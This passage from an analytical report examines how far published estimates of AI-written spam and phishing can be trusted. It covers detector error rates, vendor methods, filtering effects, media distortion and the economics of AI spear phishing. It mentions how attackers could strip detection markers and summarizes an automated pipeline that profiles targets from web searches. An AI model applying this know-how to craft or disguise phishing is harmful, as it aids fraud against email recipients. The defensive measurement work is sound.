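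After a detector's detection rate collapses, the developer has to retrain it, because correcting the estimate with the new rate would magnify the sampling error too much. If a detector catches 3.8% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the correction divides by the difference, 0.028, which multiplies the sampling error in the flag rate by about 36. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on text from each company's current and past models together, the median detection rate was 99.3%.

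The training data needs to keep text from past models because spammers may still use them. Classifiers trained only on text from one of OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno also suggest comparing how often a new model and its predecessors use each word, as a simple warning that a classifier may miss the new model's text. The more two models differed in word use, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other.

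Raising a detector's threshold is a poor way to avoid flagging human writing that resembles AI text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) proves that if a developer only rescales the scores or moves the threshold, the false-positive rate on such writing stays the same at any given detection rate. To reduce these false positives without missing more AI text, the detector has to use different evidence.

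### Finding recent human email

Ren and colleagues discussed the shortage of recent human text with detector companies and know of no solution except paying people to write it, though they add that paid writing differs from other writing. The problem is worse for scams. If a firm paid its staff to write fake invoices without a chatbot, the results would resemble an office exercise more than the work of professional scammers.

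Old templates still in circulation are known to be human-written, but they are of little use for checking how a detector treats new human writing. The same detector gives an old template the same score as it did in 2022.

Older archives are more promising. A security firm with spam from 2012 to 2022 could repeat the simulation by Ren and colleagues, setting a threshold on the earliest mail and recording how the false-positive rate changed each year. It could also calculate separate rates for advertisements, bank notices and invoices, then weight those rates by the current mix. That would correct for changes in the mix of familiar topics but not for new topics. The weights would also be uncertain, since they should reflect only current mail written by humans.

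### Running several detectors

Combining detectors with different weaknesses can catch text that one of them would miss, but the results depend on how they are combined. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers, one trained on each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites. Each classifier alone wrongly flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they wrongly flagged 11.9%. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting the thresholds for the 23 classifiers jointly reduced false positives to a similar level, and they then missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

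Flagging a text whenever any one detector flags it is especially risky if one of the detectors has a high false-positive rate. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. A weighted average of the detectors' scores is safer. In *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), an average with tuned weights did better than any of the detectors it combined, particularly on paraphrased text and text from new models.

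Comparing several detectors can also reveal a change in their accuracy. If two detectors gave the same corrected share in 2023 but give 30% and 50% in 2026, the error rates of at least one have changed. But agreement between them doesn't show that either is still accurate.

Ren and colleagues propose a method that adjusts to new text without labels. It learns from known human writing and from the mixture under study, and looks for a group of texts in the mixture that differ from the known human writing. It caught 93% of the disguised abstracts that Pangram mostly missed. The method relies on AI texts resembling one another, so it could mistake a new spam template that a person wrote and sent 5,000 times for AI writing if the template differs from old email. Researchers would have to remove copies first.

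All of these methods leave some uncertainty about the current error rates, and a published estimate should include it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does this for web pages by estimating the detector's errors and the AI-written share together, so its reported ranges reflect both sampling and detection error. If a detector flags 37% of emails, and its detection rate is between 60% and 90% and its false-positive rate between 2% and 10%, the AI-written share could be anywhere from 34% to 60%.

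## Security firms' own counts

Hao and colleagues calibrated their detectors on email from before ChatGPT. Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 have published estimates of the share written by AI, including the lowest and highest published, but neither company gives a false-positive rate or a detection rate. Without those rates, nobody can correct the estimates for detection errors, so their value depends on what each company discloses about how it identified AI-written messages.

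Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 both profit from concern about phishing. Hoxhunt, for which Baker and Cartier wrote their report, trains employees to spot and report suspicious emails. KnowBe4 sells similar training and an email filter called Defend. Still, Hoxhunt's figures for most of 2025 were low enough that Baker and Cartier contrasted them with "hyped-up marketing campaigns".

### Hoxhunt's two counts

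Hoxhunt's data come from its customers' employees, who report more than 400,000 email threats a month, according to Herlevi and Gellin's *Threat Intelligence Report 2025*. For the first count, in early 2025, the company examined 386,000 malicious emails. Cartier's *AI Phishing Attacks* reported that AI had "fully crafted" between 0.7% and 4.7% of them.

Cartier doesn't explain how analysts recognized a fully crafted email, or why the result is a range. The two numbers may be the lowest and highest monthly shares, since Baker and Cartier later referred to "previous monthly analyses". A caption on Cartier's page gives only the upper number, as the share for 2025. Cartier also calls emails that AI merely improved "near impossible to track", so the count leaves them out.

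For the second count, analysts checked samples of reported phishing emails from three months for signs of AI assistance in each email or on the page it linked to. Baker and Cartier reported such signs in 4% of the November 2025 sample, 56% of the December sample and 40% of the January 2026 sample.

The samples behind the AI figures were much smaller than some coverage implied. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) introduced the figures with an analysis of more than 50 million phishing attacks and simulations, but that total covers the data for the whole report, including the fake phishing emails that Hoxhunt sends for training. Baker and Cartier don't give the sizes of the three monthly samples, but they say November's was the smallest.

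Hoxhunt does not seem to have published a monthly share for any period after January 2026. Cartier's page, which the company has updated since the second count, repeats the December peak and puts AI campaigns at "close to half" of reported attacks, which matches the December and January average of 48%. The page also still has sentences from the first count, including the claim that traditional human-made phishing still dominates, so people can quote it for either conclusion. Baker and Cartier wrote that the December trend had "held steady into 2026", although the share fell by 16 percentage points in January.

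### What the markers could mistake for AI

Baker and Cartier published the list of surface markers that the analysts used, so other people can test the method. Most of the markers concern an email's design or code rather than its wording.

The most specific marker is a labelled HTML comment. HTML is the code that sets out a web page or formatted email, and a comment is a note in that code that the reader never sees. The analysts found comments and generic section labels such as "Main Content" and "Click to Call", and Baker and Cartier note that language models commonly produce neat HTML with descriptive labels. Human web designers also label their code, as do the template programs that marketers use. A fraudster who copies a genuine newsletter also copies its comments, so if the company built the newsletter with AI, the fake will carry the marker even though the fraudster used no AI.

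HTML comments also can't show who wrote the visible text, because a model can build a template around old text written by a person. Counting comments misses AI-written emails in plain text, such as a two-line request for gift cards, because they have no HTML. Attackers who know about the marker can delete every comment with a short program.

The design markers are weaker evidence. They include rounded corners and highlighted boxes with a thick left border in a darker shade of the text color, both of which web designers used long before ChatGPT. Another marker is an emoji beside the requested action, such as a telephone next to "Call Support". Marketers also use emojis, and in March 2025 KnowBe4 noted that legitimate senders were putting more symbols in their subject lines. A scammer who imitates current marketing will copy these features without using a chatbot.

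Polished grammar and formal language are probably the weakest markers, since any notice copied from a real bank has both. Herlevi and Gellin found that many phishing emails in languages other than English were grammatically correct but followed English sentence structure. They inferred that someone had written the emails in English and machine-translated them. Translation software could do that before 2022, and a person could have written the English original.

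Herlevi and Gellin also compared two fake Microsoft warnings about a full mailbox, a plain one from 2023 and one from 2025 with branding and a footer. They judged the newer one to be probably AI-generated, though they noticed that the plain one looked more like Microsoft's real notices. More elaborate design is a reasonable hint of AI use, but better design software or a more ambitious human designer could also produce it.

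Two other signs of AI in their report have older explanations. Many emails that Hoxhunt thought AI had made showed Microsoft's logo as a table of four colored cells instead of an image. Herlevi and Gellin acknowledge that this trick is not new, although they saw more of it in the third quarter of 2025. Other emails contained leftover placeholders such as "##victimdomain##", where a program should have inserted the recipient's details. Ordinary mail-merge software can leave these too, so they are evidence of automation but not of a language model.

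Several weak markers can together be strong evidence that AI wrote an email, but only if they occur independently. Suppose AI writes 4% of phishing emails, and each of three markers appears in 60% of those emails and 10% of the others. If the markers are independent, an email with all three has a 90% chance of being written by AI. If they always occur together, because one popular template contains all three, the second and third add no information and the chance is 20%.

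Looking for the same markers in phishing from before ChatGPT would show how often they produce false positives. Baker and Cartier report no such test, but anyone with an archive of phishing emails from 2021 could run one. If 3% of those emails had enough markers to count as AI-assisted, most of November's 4% could be false positives, though correcting for them would barely change December's 56%.

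### Why the share jumped in December

The analysts flagged only 4% of the November sample, which is evidence that human-made phishing rarely contained the markers at that time. If they applied the same criteria in December and human-made phishing had changed little, then at least 52% of the December emails involved AI, and old web-design habits can't fully explain the jump.

That argument depends on consistent scoring. Baker and Cartier say the repeated presence of HTML comments supported their assessment. Analysts notice a repeated feature more easily in a large December sample than in a small November one. If they noticed the pattern only in December and did not recheck the earlier samples, they may have missed examples there. Scoring all three samples again with the final list, without showing the analysts the dates, would settle the question.

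The change from "fully crafted" to signs of "AI assistance" probably explains little of the jump. Baker and Cartier describe one method for all three months, so the definition should have been as broad in November as in December. A broader definition should also have raised November's share above the earlier ones, but they found it consistent with the higher end of previous months. Perhaps few emails then were only partly AI-made. More likely, analysts had relied on similar signs all along and "fully crafted" was an overstatement, since nobody can tell from a finished email whether a model did all the work or only some.

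November's small sample is not enough to explain the jump either. Even if it contained only 25 independent emails, one of them flagged, the true share would be unlikely to exceed about 20%. The uncertainty would be greater if the sample came from a handful of campaigns, because emails built from the same template are not independent.

Hoxhunt's breakdown of the AI-assisted emails from November and December suggests that the December surge did not come from a single campaign with one theme. Fake offers were the largest theme, at 18.6%, followed by impersonations of financial services at 13.1%, invoices at 8.3% and HR departments at 8.2%. If every fake offer came from one campaign and the same proportions held in December, removing that campaign would lower the December share only from 56% to about 51%. Monthly phishing figures can still swing widely on one theme. In October 2022, fake fax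 notifications made up 30.8% of the phishing detected by Egress, according to the 2023 edition of what is now the KnowBe4 report series.

A single source of templates is harder to rule out. Baker and Cartier found the same boxes, buttons and comments in emails that impersonated very different organizations. Many criminals buy phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of email templates and fake login pages. If the seller of a popular kit used a model to redesign its templates in December, emails from hundreds of buyers could contain the markers within weeks, even if their stories differed. Hoxhunt would be right to call those emails AI-assisted, but the surge would reflect one seller's decision. That would explain the speed of the change better than hundreds of criminals independently taking up chatbots in the same month. Counting the distinct templates in the December sample would test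 this explanation.

The surge could also reflect a failure of email filters rather than greater use of AI, since Hoxhunt sees only what the filters let through. Suppose criminals send 10,000 phishing emails, 3,000 of them made by AI, and filters let through 0.5% of the AI-made emails (15) and 5% of the rest (350). The AI share in inboxes is then 4%. If a new template gets 15% of the same 3,000 AI-made emails past the filters, 450 arrive and the share rises to 56%.

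Herlevi and Gellin report that the share of malicious emails using QR codes, the square barcodes that open a link when a phone scans them, rose from almost zero to over 20% in October 2023, then fell below 2% in the first half of 2025. They attribute the spike to a gap in the filters, and say that attackers hid the codes in attachments or changed techniques after it closed. The January fall in AI-assisted phishing may have been the start of a similar decline, but two months are too few to tell.

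Monthly totals of reported emails would help to choose among these explanations, but Baker and Cartier don't publish them. Hoxhunt's advertised 14-fold increase is a rise in the share of reported emails with AI markers, from 4% to 56%. For every 100 emails reported in November, four had markers and 96 did not. If the number without markers stayed at 96, the number with them must have grown from four to 122, a 30-fold increase. If the total instead stayed at 100, the number without markers fell from 96 to 44. Several customers told Hoxhunt that AI phishing had inundated them over the holidays, which fits the first case better.

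### KnowBe4's series

KnowBe4 has reported much higher shares since March 2025, based on emails that Defend analyzed.

| Period | Share involving AI | Unit | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 73.8% | phishing emails | March 2025 |
| September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% | phishing emails | March 2025 |
| 2024 | 79.9% | attacks | April 2026 |
| 2025 | 84% | attacks | April 2026 |
| Six months before the 2026 report | 85.8% | attacks | April 2026 |

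KnowBe4 changed its unit between the two reports. In its announcement of the 2025 report, it wrote that 82.6% of phishing emails "exhibited some use of AI". In its announcement a year later, it wrote that 86% of "phishing attacks" were AI-driven. An attack could mean one email or a whole campaign, and KnowBe4 counts emails and campaigns separately elsewhere in the 2026 report. If the meaning changed along with the word, the last three rows of the table don't measure the same thing as the first two.

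The change of unit might also explain why KnowBe4 has given two figures for 2024. It gave 73.8% in March 2025 and now gives 79.9%, without mentioning the revision. The difference of 6.1 percentage points is larger than the 4.1-point growth the company reports between 2024 and 2025.

Alongside the 82.6%, KnowBe4 claimed a "53.5% YoY increase", meaning an increase over the year before. If the share itself rose by 53.5%, it was about 54% in the same months a year earlier. That fits the older figure for 2024, a 73.8% average for the year. With equal numbers of emails each month, that average implies a share of about 74% for mid-February to mid-September 2024, consistent with a steady climb from 54% to 82.6%. The newer figure of 79.9% implies 84% for those months, so AI use would have jumped from 54% to 84% in early 2024 and hardly changed in the two years that followed. The increase might instead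 refer to the number of emails that used AI, which can grow even if the share does not. KnowBe4 doesn't specify which it means.

Later growth was much slower. ITWeb's *Phishing report highlights rise of AI and legitimate platform hijacking* (2025) quoted Jack Chapman, KnowBe4's head of threat intelligence, describing "a 5.1% increase in the use of AI". This matches the relative increase from 79.9% to 84%. Growth had to slow at this level, because a share of 80% can grow by at most a quarter before it reaches 100%.

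### What KnowBe4 counts as AI

KnowBe4 doesn't define "use of AI" where it gives the 82.6% figure, and it lists no markers. The closest thing to a clue is the overlap between AI use and what it calls polymorphic phishing, a series of almost identical emails with small differences. In March 2025 KnowBe4 reported that 76.4% of phishing emails in 2024 had at least one polymorphic feature, and that 90.9% of polymorphic emails showed some use of AI. Together with the overall AI share of 73.8%, these figures imply that 94% of the emails it linked to AI were polymorphic, and that only about 18% of the emails with no polymorphic feature showed any use of AI.

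Attackers may use AI mainly to vary their emails. But KnowBe4 may also have treated variation as a sign of AI, in which case the overlap follows from the definition. That would be a problem because emails can be varied without AI. KnowBe4's examples include the subject lines "United Health Care #az0vw#k8dpj" and "Delta Airlines--#h2yii#gcpb", and a few lines of ordinary code can add random characters like these. The three most common alterations it found were to logos, link destinations and the sender's domain, all of which a program can change without a language model.

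The polymorphic figures are also inconsistent. The monthly chart in the 2025 report peaks at 74.3% in December 2024, so the full-year share can't have been 76.4% if both describe the same emails. KnowBe4's 2026 report gave 56.9% for 2024, close to the average of the months on the chart. The chart may cover only mass phishing, for which the 2025 report gave a yearly figure of 57.49%. If 56.9% is right for all phishing, the implied AI share among non-polymorphic emails rises from 18% to 51%, and the clue about the definition becomes much weaker.

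Several uses of AI that KnowBe4 describes in the 2026 report leave no trace in an email. A filter can detect that a false invoice addresses the building firm's accounts clerk by name, but not whether the fraudster found the name with a chatbot or by reading the firm's website. Mail-merge software could also have inserted it. KnowBe4 must have either inferred this kind of AI use from features such as personalization or not counted it. It does not explain which in the text of the report, nor does it give data there for its estimate that AI-driven attacks are "seven times more efficient" than attacks that rely on manual research.

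KnowBe4 presents the 85.8% as confirming an earlier prediction that "some form of AI" would soon play a part in almost every phishing attack. With a definition that broad, the share may approach 100% as AI becomes part of ordinary software, whether or not fraudsters change how they write. The company is more cautious about who writes the emails, describing the work in the same report's question-and-answer section as "a blended approach" between people and language models.

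As evidence, KnowBe4 points to the average length of a phishing email, which rose from 497 characters in 2022 to 1,011. Measuring length doesn't require classifying individual emails, but estimating the AI-written share from it requires a further assumption. If human-written emails still average 497 characters and AI-written ones average 1,100, AI writes 85% of phishing emails. If AI-written ones average 1,500, the share is 51%. Attackers can also lengthen emails by hiding irrelevant text in them to confuse filters. The average hasn't kept rising either, since KnowBe4 gave a higher figure, 1,058 characters, for the winter of 2024–25.

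In October 2023, when he held a similar post at Egress, Chapman himself told a reader that "no person or tool can definitively tell you" whether a chatbot wrote an attack. Infosecurity Magazine covered this under the headline *AI-Generated Phishing Emails Almost Impossible to Detect, Report Finds*, which readers could take to mean that filters can't stop such emails. Egress's claim was about authorship, which it argued doesn't matter as long as the defenses catch the attack.

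Chapman's answer is consistent with the 82.6% that KnowBe4 published 17 months later, because a company can estimate a share without being certain about each email, and "some use of AI" covers more than writing. Still, KnowBe4 has not explained how it made the estimate. In the 2023 edition, Egress, now part of KnowBe4, showed a scam email that its analysts suspected a chatbot had written because the style resembled their own tests. Comparing emails with generated samples is a reasonable start, but analysts can't measure AI use this way unless they also record how often human-written emails look similar.

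KnowBe4 could apply its current criteria to emails from before ChatGPT and publish the resulting false-positive rate. It may have the data, since its report series includes figures on other features of phishing emails from as early as 2020.

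## Why the published shares disagree

Barracuda, Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 looked at different mail, counted different things as AI and used different methods. The table lists their main estimates.

| Source | Period | Collection | Unit | What counted as AI | Method | Error rates published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | April 2025 | Spam its systems detected | Email | Text from a language model | Text detector, calibrated on older mail | Not in the public summaries | 51% |
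| Barracuda | April 2025 | BEC its systems detected | Email | Text from a language model | Text detector, calibrated on older mail | Not in the public summaries | 14% |
| Cartier | Early 2025 | 386,000 malicious emails that users reported | Email | Emails "fully crafted" by AI | Not described | No | 0.7% to 4.7% |
| KnowBe4 | September 2024 to February 2025 | Phishing that its filter analyzed | Email | "Some use of AI" | Not described | No | 82.6% |
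| Baker and Cartier | November 2025 to January 2026 | Samples of phishing that passed filters and that users reported | Email | Signs of AI assistance in the email or landing page | Surface markers | No | 4%, 56%, 40% |
| KnowBe4 | Six months before the April 2026 report | Phishing attacks | "Attack" | "AI driven" | Not described | No | 86% |

### Filtering

Barracuda's estimate covers mail that its systems caught, while Hoxhunt's covers mail that filters missed. If filters stopped nearly all AI-written email, Barracuda could find 51% and Hoxhunt under 5% without either being wrong. Baker and Cartier similarly write that a "dozens-fold" rise in malicious messages reaching filters was bound to become more than a "trickle" of AI phishing in inboxes.

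Suppose that language models wrote a fraction s of the email reaching a filter. The filter lets through a fraction h of the human-written email and r times as much, rh, of the AI-written email. The AI-written email that gets through is srh of the original total, and the human-written email is (1 − s)h. Dividing the first amount by the sum of the two removes h, so the AI-written share after the filter is

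sr / (sr + 1 − s)

A share of 51% before the filter would change as follows.

| Rate at which AI-written email passes, compared with human-written email (r) | AI-written share after the filter |
|---|---|
| Twice the rate | 68% |
| The same rate | 51% |
| Half | 34% |
| One fifth | 17% |
| One tenth | 9% |
| One twentieth | 4.9% |

r would have to be about one twentieth to turn 51% into under 5%. For example, a filter that missed 5% of human-written spam would have to miss only 0.25% of AI-written spam. Barracuda's 51% is a share of the mail it caught, not of all the mail that arrived, but the two shares are almost equal if the filter stops nearly everything.

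Baker and Cartier's explanation requires an even smaller r. If malicious mail grew 24-fold and language models wrote all of the added mail, they would have written 96% of what reached the filters. For that share to fall below 5% in inboxes, r would have to be less than 1/400.

The available evidence suggests that r may be above 1. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, found that spam reworded by a language model could get past one open-source filter more easily, though they cautioned that their old emails or choice of filter might explain the result. Barracuda also thinks polished text probably helps email get through. If r is above 1, filtering would raise the AI-written share in inboxes above 51%, and the gap with Hoxhunt would be harder to explain.

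Filters also check more than wording. Baker and Cartier found that 20.3% of the AI-assisted emails hid a malicious destination behind an open redirect, a link on one website that forwards the visitor to another. Whether a filter catches such an email may depend mostly on the link, whoever wrote the text, which would tend to keep r close to 1.

Hoxhunt's collection is filtered a second time, because it includes only the emails that employees choose to report. The two effects multiply. If employees reported AI-written phishing half as often as other phishing, r would need to be one tenth instead of one twentieth. If they reported it a quarter as often, r would need to be one fifth. Employees may well report polished emails less often because more of them are fooled, but the filters would still have to be much better at stopping AI-written email than human-written email.

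KnowBe4's figures are further evidence against filtering as the main explanation. KnowBe4 reports on phishing that got past Microsoft's filter and separate filtering products called secure email gateways, so at least some of its collection had also been filtered. If those filters removed nearly all AI-written email, KnowBe4 should have found a low share in that mail too. Filtering could reduce KnowBe4's 82.6% to Hoxhunt's 4.7% only if r were about one hundredth.

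Filtering alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. Much of it must come from differences in the type of message and the definition of AI use.

### Type of message

Barracuda's two figures are the best evidence of how message type affects the estimate, because they come from the same company, month and detection method. The estimate is 51% for spam and 14% for BEC. To get from 14% to Hoxhunt's 4.7%, r would have to be about 0.3, which is much more plausible than 0.05.

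Most phishing isn't BEC, however. Hoxhunt's collection includes fake prizes and bank warnings, which criminals can send in bulk like ordinary spam. Barracuda's public summary gives no AI-written share for this kind of phishing. If half of all phishing were AI-written as often as spam and the other half as often as BEC, the overall share would be 33%, and r would have to be about one tenth to bring it under 5%. Message type could therefore explain most of the gap between Barracuda and Hoxhunt if phishers work more like BEC criminals, but only part of it if they work more like spammers.

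It can't explain the gap between Hoxhunt and KnowBe4, since both companies were counting phishing.

### Definition and detection errors

KnowBe4 counted emails with "some use of AI" and Cartier counted those that AI had "fully crafted", so both could be right. If they were, and the two companies' mail was similar, about 78% of phishing emails used AI without being fully crafted by it, or roughly 17 for each fully crafted email. A broad enough definition of AI use could produce that ratio, since the share in the earlier example of 100 invoice emails ranged from 10% to 80% depending on what was counted.

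Hoxhunt's second count makes this explanation less convincing. Baker and Cartier looked for signs of AI assistance in both the email and the landing page, and still found them in only 4% of the November sample. The definition can explain the gap only if most of the AI use that KnowBe4 counted leaves none of the signs Hoxhunt looked for. That could be true of research on recipients, though such research doesn't count toward the AI-written share. It could also be true of substantial rewording in plain-text emails, which does count.

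If the two companies had both been trying to measure the AI-written share of the same mail in early 2025, they might instead have made different mistakes.

| True AI-written share | AI-written emails Hoxhunt recognized, at most | Human-written emails KnowBe4 wrongly counted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 100% | 82% |
| 30% | 16% | 75% |
| 82.6% | 6% | 0% |

Whatever the true share, Hoxhunt, KnowBe4 or both would have made very large errors. Large errors by Hoxhunt are easier to believe, because Cartier acknowledges that emails improved by AI are nearly impossible to track. A share under 5% would also be well below the 18% that Liang and colleagues estimated for ordinary consumer complaints. Hoxhunt's early figures were therefore probably too low as estimates of the AI-written share, but KnowBe4's figure isn't necessarily right, since the true share could lie anywhere in between.

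### Unit, month and customers

KnowBe4's 86% refers to "attacks", but *The Register*, in *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026), and the email company Paubox, in *86% of phishing campaigns now use AI as attacks expand beyond email* (2026), both reported it as a share of campaigns. If they are right about the unit, the filter formula can convert the figure into a share of emails, with r as the average size of a campaign that uses AI divided by the average size of one that doesn't. For 86% of campaigns to account for 51% of emails, the average AI campaign would have to be about one sixth as large as the average of the others. To account for 5%, it would have to be less than one hundredth as large.

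The effect appears much smaller in KnowBe4's own figures. The company first reported the AI share for 2024 as 73.8% of emails and later as 79.9% of attacks. If "attack" means a campaign and nothing else changed between the two figures, AI campaigns had on average about 30% fewer emails than other campaigns. At that ratio, 86% of campaigns would be 81% of emails, so counting emails instead of campaigns would lower the share by only about five points.

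The choice of month can matter far more. Hoxhunt's share rose from 4% in November 2025 to 56% in December. But timing alone doesn't explain the gap between Hoxhunt and KnowBe4, whose six-month period began that autumn and included all three of Hoxhunt's samples. If each month had the same number of emails, and AI played a part in every phishing email in the other three months, the average of 4%, 56%, 40% and three months at 100% would be 67%, well below KnowBe4's 86%.

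The companies' customers also differ. Most of Barracuda's recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, while Cartier describes Hoxhunt's data as coming from users in more than 130 countries. If criminals used AI mainly to write English, this difference could lower Hoxhunt's share. But even if they used it only for mail to English-speaking countries, and that mail made up half of Hoxhunt's collection, the AI-written share of that half would still have been under 10% in early 2025.

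### Which gaps remain

Moderate assumptions can explain the gap between Barracuda's spam figure and Hoxhunt's early count. Suppose AI wrote 33% of phishing, the figure for an even mix of spam-like and BEC-like emails. If AI-written emails were half as likely as the others to get past the filters and be reported, the share in Hoxhunt's collection would be about 19%. If its analysts then recognized a quarter of the AI-written emails, they would report just under 5%. Those numbers are invented, and other combinations would also work. The published details aren't enough to choose among them.

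The gap between Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 is harder to explain. Without KnowBe4's criteria and error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether its figures result from a broad definition, a high false-positive rate or both.

The companies could investigate why their shares disagree by exchanging samples. For example, KnowBe4 could apply its criteria to 1,000 of the emails from Hoxhunt's early count. The disagreement would come from how the companies label email if KnowBe4 labelled about 83% of them as using AI, and from the mail they receive if it labelled about 5%. A result in between would show how much each contributes.

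Estimates for BEC also conflict. ITPro reports that 40% of BEC attacks use generative AI "in some capacity", nearly three times Barracuda's 14%. The 40% comes from research cited by the software company Kaseya, but ITPro doesn't name the study. Without the original study, readers can't tell whether the definition, the period or the method accounts for the difference.

### How the figures change in repetition

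Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people repeat an estimate without its limits. Hao and colleagues estimated that models generated *at least* about 51% of the spam *in their dataset*. Wang, writing for Columbia, changed this to 51% of "all spam emails". *AI Now Powers Over Half of Global Spam Emails, Research Finds* (Okeke, 2025) applied the estimate to the whole world, although the data came from one company's customers.

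Greenberg applied the 51% to "all malicious and spam emails" but also reported the 14% for BEC. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If BEC made up a tenth of a collection and spam the rest, the combined share would be 47%, and other malicious email could raise or lower it. The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organization's AI incident monitor, makes both changes in its title. The entry also explains an Italian news article that refers only to spam.

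The largest exaggeration is in the headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning*, which attributes "almost all of your junk mail" to AI, although the article gives the correct 51%. By contrast, Barracuda summarized *MIT Technology Review*'s later account as "at least half of spam emails", which keeps the lower bound.

Writers changed KnowBe4's figure in a different way, by replacing "some use of AI" with narrower claims. Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* (2025) described 82.6% of phishing emails as containing "AI-generated elements", which would exclude emails for which a criminal used AI only to research the target. Chen and colleagues' academic survey cited KnowBe4 for the claim that 82% of phishing emails incorporate language models. KnowBe4's statement doesn't specify language models, so an email might have counted just for containing a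 fake logo made with an image generator.

Kaseya's annual report cited "industry research" for a figure of 83%, according to ITPro. That matches KnowBe4's 82.6% after rounding, though ITPro doesn't confirm the source. A Kaseya executive said AI-generated phishing had become "the baseline", and ITPro wrote that AI now generates malicious emails by default. If the 83% is KnowBe4's, Kaseya and ITPro have turned a vague measure of AI involvement into a claim about how criminals normally write.

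Dates and units can also change. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* gives the start of KnowBe4's five-month period as September 2004 instead of September 2024, which would make the period more than 20 years long. The article also refers to emails in its text but to attacks in its headline.

Hoxhunt's December figure is the share of emails in a sample of reported emails that showed signs of AI. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* presented it as 56% of "all threats that successfully bypassed email filters" and called the attacks "highly personalized". Baker and Cartier say the campaigns were mass mailings, not individualized attacks, and that automatic personalization "is not very good yet". SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) was closer to the original. It described January's 40% as phishing attempts "showing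 signs of AI generation" and listed HTML comments among the signs.

Writers have also used the same growth figure for different quantities. Chen and colleagues report a 4,151% increase in phishing campaigns in general since ChatGPT's release, which would mean that phishing as a whole grew 42-fold. SiliconANGLE (2025), in an article about Hoxhunt's research, gives 4,151% as the growth in AI-written phishing that gets past filters, and says that all phishing that gets past filters grew by 49%. By those figures, AI-written phishing could have grown 42-fold and still make up less than 5% of the phishing that gets past filters, if it started at about 0.2%.

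## Why the share does not show how often messages succeed

The published shares describe how criminals produce their email. They don't measure how many people fall for it, because the number of victims depends on three other quantities as well:

victims = N[s·a + (1 − s)·h]

N is the number of messages sent, and s is the AI-written share, such as Barracuda's 51% for spam. The success rate is a for AI-written messages and h for human-written ones.

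Suppose criminals send 1,000,000 messages, models wrote half of them, and 0.1% of the human-written ones succeed. The 500,000 human-written messages then produce 500 victims. The total depends on a:

| Success per AI-written message (a) | Victims of AI-written messages | All victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, half of h | 250 | 750 |
| 0.1%, equal to h | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.3%, three times h | 1,500 | 2,000 |

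Even a perfect detector would measure a share of 50% in every row. If people had written all the messages, there would have been 1,000 victims. With the same 50% share, the number of victims could therefore have fallen by a quarter, stayed the same or doubled.

AI can also change N. Suppose criminals still send the 500,000 human-written messages, but AI lets them add 2,500,000 more that are half as likely to succeed. There would be 1,750 victims. AI would have increased the number of victims even though its messages succeeded less often, and nobody could infer either fact from the AI-written share of 83%.

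### Why attackers might adopt AI that works no better

Criminals could have taken up AI even if it didn't make their messages succeed more often, because their profit also depends on what each message costs them.

In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimated the profit from spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. In their experiment, 54% of people who received an email written by a human expert clicked the link, as did 54% of those who received one written by AI. But an expert email took about 30 minutes to make, while an AI email took about one minute of human time and four cents of computing.

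In their model, a successful attack is worth $136, 2.35% of clicks lead to one, and the attacker's time costs $2.25 an hour, a global average wage. After that wage is subtracted, the expert method earns about $1.20 an hour and the AI method $98. Nearly all of the difference comes from the time the AI saves. Under the same assumptions, the AI method would still earn as much per hour as the expert method if its click rate fell from 54% to about 3.4%.

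That calculation assumes that the attacker never runs out of people to email. If he has a fixed list of targets, he should compare profit per email instead, and the AI's click rate could fall only to about 21%. In general, switching to AI pays for an attacker with a fixed list as long as

a > h − (cost saved per message) / (value of one success)

The objection is therefore more persuasive for bulk mail. If a chatbot saves a spammer $50 on a template that he sends to a million people, it saves him $0.00005 per message. If a success is worth $136 and h is 0.1%, even a 0.1% relative drop in success per message would cost him more than he saved. His choice to use the chatbot suggests that he doesn't expect AI text to work noticeably worse. He might choose it even if the text worked no better than his own, because it saves him an afternoon.

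The sender may also be wrong about which text works better. If he sends 10,000 messages of each kind, and the true success rates are 0.1% for his own text and 0.05% for the chatbot's, he should expect ten victims from his own text and five from the chatbot's. But by chance, the chatbot's text would do at least as well as his about one time in eight.

Speed is another reason for fraudsters to switch to AI. They may value being able to produce a fake tax notice within minutes of a real announcement, even if each message works no better than their old ones.

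The objection is partly right, because better delivery can raise the success rate. The success rate per message sent is the chance that a message reaches an inbox multiplied by the chance that the recipient then responds. If rewording gets twice as many copies past a filter, the success rate doubles, even though readers find the text no more convincing. But if filters have meanwhile learned to block the old template, rewording may only restore the spammer's earlier success rate.

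### Experiments that count clicks

Researchers have to send AI text and count the responses to find out whether it works better. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues did this with 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its phishing training. They describe the study in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

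Their program searched the web for a person's email address and had a language model condense the first five results into a profile. A model then picked a plausible sender, such as a conference organizer, and wrote an email to fit the profile. About half of the employees had enough public presence for this. Of these, 3,310 were sent a personalized AI email, and another 100 were sent a personalized email written by a senior security researcher, who spent seven minutes on each and used the same kind of public information.

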